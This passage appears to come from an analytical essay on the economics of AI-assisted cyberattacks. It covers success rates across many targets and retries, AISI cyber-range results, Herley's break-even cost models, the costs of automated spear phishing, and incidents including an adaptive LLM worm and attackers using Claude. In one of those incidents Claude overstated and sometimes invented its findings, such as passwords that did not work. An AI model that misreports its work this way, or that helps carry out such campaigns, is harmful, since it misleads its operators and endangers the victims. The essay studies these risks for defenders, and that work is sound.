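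Lohn gets the same result from the defender's side, with layers of defence instead of steps. He finds that a few more layers, or slightly better ones, can offset an exponential increase in independent attempts. This is encouraging for an organisation that can add layers, but less so for a population of organisations if some of them never do.

A few weak targets can greatly reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. Suppose that 1 target in 1,000 is so badly defended that an agent passes each of 20 steps 90% of the time, while at the rest it passes each step 50% of the time. An attacker who picks targets at random then needs about 24,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with 3.1 million if every target were as well defended as the rest. Nearly all the successes would come from the weak targets, so the strength of the typical target is a poor guide to how the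 campaign will go.

Retries within a target make an even larger difference. If the agent gets three independent tries at each step and loses nothing by failing, a 50% step becomes an 87.5% step, all 20 steps succeed 6.9% of the time, and 42 targets are enough instead of 3.1 million. The reassuring argument is therefore strongest when a mistake inside the target gets the agent thrown out, because the attacker then needs millions of targets rather than the few dozen that are enough when the agent can quietly try again. This means a target is protected more by the irreversibility of each intermediate step than by the irreversibility of the final harm.

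Agents are getting better at recovering from mistakes. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, said that leading systems struggled with "recovering from basic errors in longer workflows". Models tested at the end of the year repaired their own tools and changed their approach when something didn't work.

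Having more targets can also partly make up for weaker planning. Jeong and colleagues measured success rates on Sokoban of 5% for ReAct and 46% for TAPE. At those rates, assuming independent outcomes, someone would need 59 puzzles with ReAct and five with TAPE for a 95% chance of solving at least one, or about twelve times as many with ReAct. An attacker might easily send twelve times as many phishing messages, but there are too few national power grids to attack twelve times as many.

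But extra targets make up only for planning failures that happen some of the time. If the agent never thinks of a step that every route requires, its success rate is zero, and trying more targets helps only if some of them don't require that step.

### What published test results imply

Published measures of ability often report how long a task an agent can complete reliably. In one such measure, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines reliability as success in 80% of attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached that level on hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes.

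An attacker with many targets can succeed with much lower reliability. If a longer task were simply a chain of 16-minute tasks, each completed 80% of the time, the model would complete 20 in a row, or more than five hours of expert work, about 1.2% of the time. An attacker with 259 targets would then have a 95% chance of at least one success. Real tasks aren't simple chains, and long ones may contain obstacles that short ones lack. Even so, a defender can learn little from an 80% reliability threshold about what an agent could do once in a hundred tries.

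AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network, from a first look around to complete control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by AISI, reports that in April 2026 this model, made by the US company Anthropic, became the first to finish the range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, a later version of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5, from the US company OpenAI, finished in 3 of 10.

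If an attacker could find many networks exactly like this one, a 30% success rate would give at least a 95% chance of one or more complete takeovers after nine networks. At a 60% success rate, four networks would be enough. Out of 100 such networks, the attacker would completely take control of 30 on average at the lower rate and 60 at the higher one.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, which would put the number of networks needed between three and 44. Six in ten are compatible with about 26% to 88%. These intervals overlap so much that luck could account for some of the difference between the two checkpoints on this range. However, the newer checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one never completed it.

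Cooling Tower simulates a network that controls industrial equipment. The earlier checkpoint got stuck in the network's ordinary office-computer sections, before reaching the specialised part, so success on one simulated company network didn't carry over to another. This is a problem for the calculation above, because ten attempts at one range show only how much results vary at a single target, not how much they vary between targets.

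Suppose the model succeeds in 30% of attempts at half of all similar networks and never succeeds at the other half. The attacker would then need 19 networks instead of nine. An attacker who kept trying one network, without knowing which kind it was, would never have more than a 50% chance of success.

Several features of the range also make it easier than a real network. AISI notes that the range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The tester also gave the model network access at the start, whereas a real attacker has to get in first.

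Each missing obstacle would multiply the number of networks needed. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and removing the agent at each of the 32 steps. The 30% rate then falls to about 6%, and the attacker needs 51 networks. If the attacker also gets initial access to only 1 network in 50, the number rises to about 2,600. The 5% and 1-in-50 figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that being caught at one network doesn't harm the attempts at others. Many criminals can run campaigns against a few thousand targets, so these two obstacles alone might not prevent a success.

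The 5% detection rate is hard to replace with a measured one. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), another test of AI systems on simulated networks, found that the systems struggled with the long chains of steps that follow a break-in and left warning signals when defences were active. Results also varied a lot from run to run. That variation is a defect for a company that wants a dependable automated tester, but it helps an attacker with many targets because a failed run is weaker evidence that the next will fail too.

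According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, two later models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, came close to completing the 32-step range. AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, describes a simulated research company with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of the runs it completed, and a twelfth stopped because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

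Twelve successes in twelve runs are still compatible with a true rate as low as about 78%, but at that rate an attacker hardly needs repeated attempts. Two networks of the same kind would give a 95% chance of at least one success, and each further network would mostly add another victim. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, seems to have failed for the same reason each time. More copies of the same network would probably not have helped it, and the newer model succeeded because it was more capable.

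Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons for caution about the results. The range ran automated protection on its computers but had no security team or incident responders. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the protections built into Windows. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so these runs measured what the models could do from partly inside the network.

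Other differences make real networks easier to attack. The simulated network was small, with no real users to make mistakes and no neglected old equipment. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at the National Cyber Security Centre, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live company networks. He also said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

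Help Net Security reports that Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. For an attacker who doesn't care which company it is, the size of that share matters more than whether the models can break into a well-defended organisation. If the share were 1% and the attacker tried about 300 randomly chosen companies once each, at least one attempt would probably succeed, provided that earlier failures didn't put the remaining companies on guard.

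When an attack depends on finding a new flaw in widely used software, attempts on different targets aren't independent. If an agent can't find a flaw in a program, trying it against a thousand companies that run that program won't help. If it does find one, the same flaw may give access to many of those companies at once. The attempts that count are therefore the searches for a flaw, and an attacker gets more of them by searching more programs. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found several previously unknown flaws that the older model had missed, but most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category.

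## What an attempt costs and which targets are worth trying

The calculations so far have treated attempts as free, so an attacker loses nothing by trying 30,000 targets for one success. Real attempts take time or money. An attacker who wants money has no reason to try a target that brings in less, on average, than the attempt costs, so usually only a small share of possible targets are worth trying.

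### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley sorts attacks by how their cost grows with the number of people attacked. He calls an attack scalable if doubling that number adds very little to the cost, as with spam, viruses and generic phishing. All other attacks, which he calls non-scalable or targeted, require some effort for each victim, so their cost rises in proportion to the number of victims. He counts spear phishing, which uses information about the recipient to make a message convincing, as targeted.

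*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) cites a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, each email cost less than a thousandth of a cent. An attacker who spent an hour at the minimum wage on each victim could reach only 386 people for the same $2,800.

The spammer therefore reaches about 900,000 times as many people. To earn as much, the targeted attacker must make up that factor with a higher success rate, a larger gain per victim, or both. Personal detail makes up only a little of the difference. In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails succeeded 16% of the time and targeted ones 72%, or 4.5 times as often. The targeted attacker would still need to take about 200,000 times as much from each victim.

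This is why Herley expects targeted attackers to look for the rich and ignore almost everyone else. Fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. Mass attackers' costs barely rise with the number of targets, so he drew the opposite conclusion for them in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*: "you attack everyone as often as possible." He also found that even if personalising spam emails made them 4.5 times as successful, the extra cost had to stay below $0.00002 per email, which ruled out any human effort.

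### Summed effort and the weakest link

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Florêncio and Herley, argues that mass attackers care about their total effort across everyone they attack, because they don't know in advance who has which weakness and have to look for it in everyone. Security advice often assumes instead that an attacker will try every route until one works, so a person is only as safe as their weakest defence. That is a fair description of an attacker who wants a particular person's account, but the paper argues that it doesn't describe someone who attacks people in bulk.

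Their example is a bank account that opens to anyone who knows the name of the owner's dog. Some such accounts exist, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth. Suppose each name takes 50 cents' worth of work to find, one account in 100,000 can be opened with the dog's name, and each of those accounts yields $2,000. The attacker would spend $500,000 and collect $20,000 from ten accounts.

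So a weakness can be common enough to produce many victims and still not be worth looking for. Whether it is worth looking for depends on the cost of the search. If a language model could find each name for half a cent, the same search would cost $5,000 and make a profit of $15,000, even though nobody's security had become worse.

### The break-even rule

An attempt pays for itself on average if the gain per success, multiplied by the success rate, exceeds the cost of the attempt. The lowest success rate at which a target is worth trying is therefore

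break-even success rate = cost per attempt / gain per success

For a gain of $1,000, the rule gives these figures:

| Cost per attempt | Break-even success rate | Attempts per success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | 5% | 20 |
| $5 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 10 cents | 0.01% | 10,000 |

An attacker who pays $50 per attempt needs a fairly competent agent or must be good at picking weak targets. At 10 cents per attempt, he can break even with one success in 10,000 if that success brings in $1,000. Cutting the cost per attempt by a factor of 500 makes up for a success rate 500 times lower, as long as there are enough targets.

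The cost has to include everything the attacker spends, from finding the target to turning a success into cash. The rule also describes average results, and an attacker might run out of money before reaching them. At break-even, a 95% chance of at least one success takes 59 attempts at $50 each or about 30,000 at 10 cents each. Either way the total is roughly $3,000, three times the gain from one success, so a small-time criminal could go broke on a campaign that would pay off in the long run.

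### When viable victims are rare

An attacker can save money by trying only people who look promising, but he will misjudge some of them. Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* treats this as the problem a doctor faces with an imperfect test. A person is viable if attacking them yields a profit. A false positive is someone the attacker pursues without making a profit, and the density of viable victims is their share of the population.

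An attacker who pursues everyone makes money only if the density of viable targets exceeds the cost of an attempt divided by the gross gain from a success. If 1% of people are viable, a successful attack has to bring in more than 100 times the cost of an attempt.

An attacker who would lose money by pursuing everyone has to choose targets, and he then misses many viable people. Suppose a success brings in $10, an attempt costs $1, and the attacker judges targets quite well, picking the viable person 90% of the time when shown one viable and one non-viable person. The first row below follows Herley's worked example, scaled to 100,000 people. The other two rows apply the same method to rarer victims and cheaper attempts.

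| Viable people in 100,000 | Cost per attempt | People worth pursuing | Victims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | $1 | about 24,600 | about 8,200 |
| 1,000 | $1 | about 1,600 | about 340 |
| 1,000 | 1 cent | about 65,000 | about 985 |

A tenfold drop in the density of viable targets cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24, because the attacker has to give up on everyone except the most likely prospects. From a lower starting density, according to Herley, a tenfold drop can cut the number of victims by a factor of 1,000. If attempts become 100 times cheaper, almost all of this protection disappears, because the attacker can still profit after misjudging tens of thousands of people, even though he is no better at judging them.

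When attempts are expensive, very rare victims are hard to find profitably. If one person in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, Herley calculates that he needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among viable people as among the rest. For comparison, screening mammograms flag women who have breast cancer only about 14.5 times as often as women who don't. The attacker also has to find many victims before he can learn which signs to look for.

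This answers the question in Herley's title, "Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?" The first email of an advance-fee scam takes almost no effort to send, but each reply leads to a long correspondence. An absurd story about a fortune in West Africa puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer spends his time on people who are likely to pay. This explanation follows from Herley's model and fits the scammers' behaviour, but it doesn't show that scammers reason this way.

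### Breadth and depth together

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models are changing these costs. They estimate the value of an attack with a simple formula:

value = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a software flaw. The cost of building one is paid up front and hardly depends on how many people use the software, so criminals have had two sensible strategies. They could put great effort into one valuable target, such as a bank, or make the same crude attack on millions of people. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, takes the second approach because almost everyone wants their files back.

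Carlini and colleagues expect language models to let attackers go after many targets while tailoring the attack to each one. A model could look for flaws in programs with only a few thousand users, too few to justify a human expert's time. After a break-in, it could read each victim's files and work out what that person would pay most to keep private.

They also explain why unreliable models suit attackers. Made-up answers are a serious problem in safety-critical work, but an attacker can discard them. If 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, they write, the attacker loses only 10% of the potential value. This applies the idea of retrying across targets to money.

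The argument gets the direction right but understates the effect, because a 10% loss of income can wipe out a thin profit. Someone who spends $100 to earn $110 would earn only $99 and lose $1. The error rate in the researchers' own test was also much higher than 10%. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 small browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54 cases, and the researchers confirmed 19 of them by hand.

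Three of the 19 flaws were severe. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw, not counting the human checking. Companies with millions of users paid an average reward of $501 for reports of this kind of flaw, so Carlini and colleagues thought finding one in a tiny extension was very unlikely to be worth the money. They called the cost "prohibitively expensive" at the time.

Some of their other attacks were also too expensive to use on many targets. They searched the published emails of about 150 employees of Enron, a collapsed energy company, for blackmail material. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague, but processing the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee. Finding passwords in the same emails came closer to being profitable. Conventional software found about 300 for $1.50, while cheap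 language models found over 600 for $60 to $100. The researchers estimated that the models were the better choice if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

These figures are from early 2025, and Carlini and colleagues expected costs to keep falling. They noted that GPT-4o mini found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 had, at a hundredth of the price. A model that could check its own reports would also remove the human labour that their $270 left out. Tests of GPT-6 Astra show that newer models are much better at finding flaws, but not how much a criminal would have to spend per success.

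### What an automated phishing email costs

Phishing has better cost figures, because researchers can send the emails and count the clicks. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that searched the web for information about a person, wrote them a personal email and sent it. They divided 101 participants at random into four groups:

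| Type of email | Share who clicked the link |
| --- | --- |
| Generic phishing message | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated | 54% |
| Automated, with a person checking and correcting | 56% |

The automated emails cost about four cents each. Doing the same research and writing by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes per person.

With about 25 people in each group, the difference between 12% and 54% is too large to be chance, but neither figure is precise. The true click rate for automated emails could be anywhere from about a third to nearly three quarters. The participants were mostly students and others connected with universities, who had signed up for a study in return for a $5 gift card. They expected targeted marketing emails and had told the researchers their university and field, which helped the tool identify them. The tool ran mainly on GPT-4o and Claude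 3.5 Sonnet, which are now more than two years old. Newer models may write more convincing emails, but recipients and spam filters have changed too.

A person who clicks may still close the page without typing anything. Heiding and colleagues had no data on how many clicks lead to a payout, so they borrowed figures from legitimate marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of visitors buy, with a median of 2.35%. They assumed that each successful fraud brings in $136. At a click rate of 53.8%, an automated email then earns an average of $136 × 53.8% × 2.35%, or about $1.72.

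They weighed this against five cents of fixed costs per email and one minute of human work. At Russian wages, which they used to represent a low-wage country, automated phishing made about $95 an hour at the median rate, while expert-written phishing lost $2 an hour. At the highest rate, automated phishing made $339 an hour and expert-written phishing made $6. Their headline claim that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for large audiences rests on ratios of this size. They estimated that building the tool would cost about $16,000, so it pays off only for someone with many targets.

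A larger study suggests that the click rate would be lower under ordinary conditions. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 staff of a German university as part of its security training. Their system started with only an email address and used free models running on the researchers' own computers. About 10% of people sent an automated personal email clicked, compared with about 4% for generic messages and 24% for personal emails that a researcher had spent seven minutes on.

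Everyone had received a warning a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the click rates. But the university's spam filter let all the emails through, which a criminal couldn't count on.

Czybik and colleagues put the cost at about three cents per email, but their total of $150 for 3,310 recipients works out to about 4.5 cents. At either figure, automation was much cheaper per click than the human writer. At three cents and a 10% click rate, each click cost about 30 cents. The human writer got more clicks per email, but each click would have cost about $2.60 at the Russian wage in the earlier study.

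The claim that personalisation "almost triples" the click rate probably overstates its effect. Everyone who received a personal email had public information online, but most people in the generic groups had none. In small control groups of staff who had public information but received generic messages, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked, so people who were easy to research may also have been somewhat more likely to click on any email. The staff with the most public information were the least likely to click on personal emails.

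The lower click rate makes a large difference to how many emails an attacker would have to send to recover the cost of building the tool. The middle column below shows Heiding and colleagues' estimates, and the last column repeats their calculation with a click rate of 10%.

| Share of clicks that lead to a payout | Emails needed at a 54% click rate | Emails needed at a 10% click rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
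| 7.9% | 2,859 | about 17,300 |
| 2.35% | 10,213 | about 90,000 |
| 0.6% | 54,123 | never breaks even |

Automated phishing still looks profitable in most of these cases, but 90,000 people is the population of a small city, while 10,000 is the staff of a large company. A criminal who could buy a ready-made tool would need to target far fewer people.

### How much of Herley's limit survives

Herley's limit still holds in the case he worked out. Three cents is 1,500 times the $0.00002 that the 2010 spammer could afford to add to each email, so personalising that campaign would still lose a lot of money. But in the German study, personal emails raised the click rate by about six percentage points over the human-written generic message, so at three cents each they are worth the extra money if a click brings in at least about 50 cents. Under the payouts that Heiding and colleagues assumed, a click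 is worth between about 80 cents and $11.

Spear phishing also remains non-scalable by Herley's definition, because 1,000 emails cost 1,000 times as much as one. But each email now costs so little that we can no longer use the definition to judge who is safe. At the median payout rate and Russian wages, an expert who writes by hand needs about $215 from each successful fraud to break even. With the automated tool, the figure is about $11, or $60 at a click rate of 10%. Most people have more than $60 to steal, so Herley's reason for expecting ordinary people to rarely see personalised attacks largely no longer applies, at least for email.

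His analysis of false positives holds up better, because it applies to every step that takes work. At the median rate, about 43 people click for each one who pays. If a criminal had to spend ten minutes on each person who clicks, at Russian wages, the work would cost about $39 per payout, less than the $136 the fraud brings in. At the lowest rate, 167 people would click for each payout, and the work would cost about $152, more than the fraud brings in. Heiding and colleagues left this work out and acknowledge that their profit estimates are probably too high as a result. A model that could also handle the follow-up would remove much of this cost.

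Getting the money out is harder to automate. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves send the money through mules, who receive it and pass it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Herley argues that the supply of mules limits this business more than the supply of stolen passwords does, and he counts a theft that the bank reverses as a failed attempt. The fraudster therefore needs the last step to be irreversible for the victim, even though he loses very little from each failure along the way.

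Cheap attempts may also lower what criminals earn from each theft, because the price of stolen goods falls when many criminals can steal the same thing. Herley found signs of this in the markets for stolen passwords and hijacked computers. Heiding and colleagues likewise warn that the large profits may last only until people and companies adapt. Defenders can speed up the decline with decoys, such as fake bank accounts, which reduce the share of targets worth attacking. When an attempt costs a few cents, defenders need a great many decoys to make a difference, but each one can still waste hours of a criminal's time if he pursues it.

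The break-even rule gives much less protection when the gain is very large. If an intrusion costs $500 and a ransom brings in $100,000, a success rate of 0.5% is enough to break even. The rule also doesn't protect people from attackers who aren't after money. Herley limits his analysis to financial crime and notes that an attacker with unlimited resources who put unlimited value on each victim would attack everyone. A government that wants to get into a rival's power grid comes closer to this than any fraudster does, so the cost of each attempt would hardly deter it.

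## Intrusion campaigns that move on to easier targets

An attacker who spends little on each attempt can respond to a failure by trying someone else. Since November 2025, AI developers and security companies have published several accounts of break-ins that relied on language models. In the accounts that describe what happened after a failed attempt, the attackers usually moved to another target, and there is little sign that they learned from failure to attack better.

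### Leaving hardened networks for softer ones

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (Amazon Web Services, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group who broke into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The break-ins took place in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attackers searched for firewalls whose login pages were exposed to the internet and tried common passwords, which worked on devices that required only a password. They did not exploit any flaw in the product.

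The attackers used at least two commercial language models to write much of their software and draw up attack plans with expected success rates and time estimates. AWS rates the attackers' own skill as low to medium and thinks a campaign of this size would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team. People ran the campaign, so it is better evidence about criminals with AI assistance than about agents acting alone.

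Once past a firewall, the attackers tried to copy the network's central database of accounts and to reach the backups, which AWS regards as possible preparation for ransomware. At several organisations they got the whole database. Elsewhere they failed at almost anything beyond the simplest automated attack. Their notes list systems that the owners had already patched and flaws that didn't apply to the version in use. AWS found that they couldn't fix a failed attack or think of another way in, and when they met better defences they "simply moved on to softer targets rather than persisting".

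The attackers could move on to easier targets because almost any organisation would serve their purpose, and failing inside one network didn't keep them out of the next. AI let them attack more networks, though not harder ones. They sometimes tried the same victim again. In one case, they gave a model the full layout of a network they had entered, including working passwords, and asked how to reach the systems they couldn't reach with their existing tools. AWS doesn't report whether the answer helped.

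AWS also doesn't state how many firewalls the attackers tried, so we can't calculate a success rate per target. Six hundred compromised firewalls would be a 10% success rate if the attackers tried 6,000, and 0.1% if they tried 600,000. There were probably fewer victims than compromised firewalls, because some groups of devices seem to have belonged to a single organisation.

### Searching widely and attacking few

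In another case, in February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw attacked software projects on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. According to SC Media's *AI bot facilitates sweeping GitHub repository compromise*, it claimed to have scanned about 47,000 projects for a common mistake in how they run automated jobs. StepSecurity, the security company that disclosed the campaign, counted at least seven projects that the account then attacked, including some belonging to Microsoft and the monitoring company DataDog.

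Briefly's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* reports five successes among seven targets. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, counted six targets and could confirm only three successes. Robinson (2026), in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an advisory to open-source developers, confirmed that several well-known projects were compromised but did not establish how many.

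The account succeeded against five of the seven victims it picked, a rate of 71%, but against five of the 47,391 projects scanned, or about one in 9,500. The lower rate reflects how rare the mistake was among those projects. Scanning takes so little effort that an attacker can reject thousands of targets without attacking them, so a high success rate may mostly reflect careful selection.

The account used a different technique against each target, so it could fit an attack to what it found, but that is different from improving after a failure. Cohen counted 14 proposed code changes across six projects. This suggests that some projects received more than one attempt, but it isn't clear from the totals whether later attempts corrected earlier ones. Cohen calls the account "autonomous or semi-autonomous", since the account's description of itself is weak evidence that nobody was steering it.

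### An agent that gave up on one product and chose another

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has given the most detailed account of how an agent reacts to failure. In July 2026, it reported on a Chinese-speaking attacker who had tried to break into more than 460 targets, partly by hand and partly with an agent running on the Chinese model DeepSeek. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reports that the researchers believe the attacker was independent of any state.

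Unit 42 recovered the log of one session from 7 May 2026 and found no instructions from the attacker after the initial task. The agent began with a published flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84 installations online. The attack also required a particular setting, which the candidate targets lacked. The agent noted that there were few installations and that "probably 0" were exploitable, and it stopped pursuing Langflow.

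It then compared how widely people used ten families of products, looked through recently published attack code and chose n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. A search engine for internet-connected devices listed 647,017 n8n installations worldwide, 25,209 of them in China. The agent sampled about 100 of the Chinese ones and found three that ran a vulnerable version. The attack needed a form that strangers could submit without logging in, and the log ends with none of the systems the agent reached having one.

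The agent learned from its first failure to look for a more widely used product. It missed the more useful lesson that an attack requiring an unusual setting will fail at most targets, and its second attempt failed for nearly the same reason. It chose the n8n attack for its severity rating and the popularity of the code, and according to the log it noticed the login problem only after it had found candidates.

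All the confirmed successes came from the attacker's manual work. The attacker took data from three organisations through one product and ran commands on 11 systems through another. Fourteen successes among 460 targets would be about 3%, but Unit 42 also found signs of a mass attack using a target list that the attacker had since deleted, so the counts of successes and targets may both be too low. The attacker kept returning to one Malaysian government body over several days, adjusting the attack and hiding where it came from, while the agent showed no such persistence with any single target.

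Unit 42 concludes that "the margin of failure was narrow" because only the targets' settings prevented a break-in. That is a generous reading, since the settings determine whether these systems are vulnerable and the agent never found one with the settings it needed. But the agent also searched very little. If the 100 addresses were a fair sample, finding no victim among them would still be compatible with a vulnerable share of up to 3%, or about 750 of the Chinese installations. Most of the systems it probed didn't respond, which weakens the evidence further, so a longer search might have found several victims or none.

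Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, and Unit 42's account includes a list of the company's products. Unit 42 also says the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes. That is a lot to claim for a comparison of ten product families and a sample of 100 addresses. The log is more useful than these judgements because it includes the failures.

### Targets that people chose

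Spies usually want to get into particular organisations, so a new target is a poorer substitute for one they failed to breach. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions, which is about one target in seven if that means four or five.

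People picked the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in. Claude searched the networks for weaknesses, prepared attacks, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it worked for one to four hours on a break-in while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

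Anthropic doesn't describe what the group did after a failed intrusion. Claude worked on several targets at once and kept separate notes on each, so many of the attempts were simultaneous rather than retries. The saved notes would have made it easy to return to a target after an interruption. Anthropic's account doesn't indicate that a lesson from one organisation helped at another.

Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. An agent that mistakes a failure for a success has no reason to try again. The operators had to check Claude's claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

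There are good reasons to doubt Anthropic's belief that this was the first documented cyberattack that AI carried out largely without human intervention at scale. Bengio and colleagues, writing three months later, classed the incident as semi-autonomous and knew of no real-world attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish. Anthropic inferred Claude's share of the work largely from the speed and volume of its requests, but a few minutes of human judgement can matter more than hours of scanning. Anthropic also published no technical traces, such as network addresses, for outsiders to check its account against, although AWS did so in the firewall case. And it could see only what the group did with Claude, not with any other tools.

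A later espionage campaign was similar in size. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that Anthropic's September 2026 threat report includes a Russian-aligned operation against more than 20 organisations. These spies worked on a few dozen targets, while the firewall thieves got into hundreds of devices, much as one would expect from Herley's distinction between targeted and mass attacks.

### A worm that tries again

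In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to the next. They tested it in a laboratory, where they could count every attempt. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so owners could stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks exploited. The new worm used a language model to work out an attack for each machine it encountered. The model was small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and its developer had released it publicly, so no AI company could have switched it off.

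The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, each with at least one planted weakness, and left it alone for seven days each time. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines (70% of the network) and installed working copies of itself on 20.4. Guan and colleagues say it took over 73.8% of the network, but that figure is the share of identified weaknesses that the worm exploited.

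Only 44% of individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but the worm did better overall because it retried, both across machines and on the same machine. A copy of the worm that ran out of its allotted steps on one machine moved on to another, and other copies later returned to the machines that hadn't been taken over. Each copy reasoned from scratch, so it might try something that the earlier copies hadn't.

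The worm's spread slowed, and about ten machines were still uninfected after a week. The remaining machines were probably much harder to infect, as were some of the websites that Fang and colleagues' agents attacked, although the worm may simply have run short of time.

Copies of the worm also shared the passwords they found, and the success of password attacks depended heavily on whether the worm had already found the right password elsewhere. This is clear evidence that information from one target helped against others. But the information came from successful break-ins, and it was useful because the machines belonged to one network, whereas a password from one company usually wouldn't work at another.

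Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost per new infection at zero, since the worm can run its model on the machines it captures. If so, the attacker would benefit from any success rate above zero. The main experiments didn't test the zero cost directly, because the researchers ran the model on their own shared processors. In a separate test, the worm set up the model on a captured machine and launched a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

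The network was much easier to attack than a real one. It had no antivirus software or active defenders, the worm started inside it, and every machine could reach every other. A failed attempt therefore only delayed the worm. Real networks also contain many machines with no usable weakness, and the experiment didn't test whether the worm would waste time on those.

### Whether attacking agents correct their mistakes

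In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory took a less alarming view in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They gave agents a set of hacking puzzles and observed "first-try success". The agents often solved a puzzle straight away, but when they hit an error they typically failed to find the cause or change their approach. The researchers give no figures for this pattern, so it's hard to tell how strong it was.

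In a more realistic test, ten models attempted 32 simulated attacks, and an agent passed a task if any of five attempts succeeded. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 59% on tasks with a single vulnerable machine and 37% on tasks with several machines. Most of these multi-machine tasks included both vulnerable and secure machines. It scored 13% on tasks where it had to break into one machine to reach the next. No model finished the longest chain of machines, even with five fresh attempts.

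Many agents got stuck investigating machines that had nothing wrong with them, whereas the firewall thieves moved on. An agent can take advantage of a large supply of weak targets only if it can tell when to stop working on a strong one. An operator could partly make up for an agent's poor judgement by setting a time limit for each target, but the agent would then miss some targets it could have broken into with more time.

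Liu and colleagues also write that no model got past up-to-date defensive software, but this is probably an error. Their results table shows three models succeeding at one of the three defended tasks, and those models' overall scores add up only if these successes are counted.

Bengio and colleagues also noted that agents had trouble recovering from errors, and that agents attempting long attacks issued irrelevant commands and lost track of what they had already done. They concluded that real attacks still usually involved people and AI systems working together.

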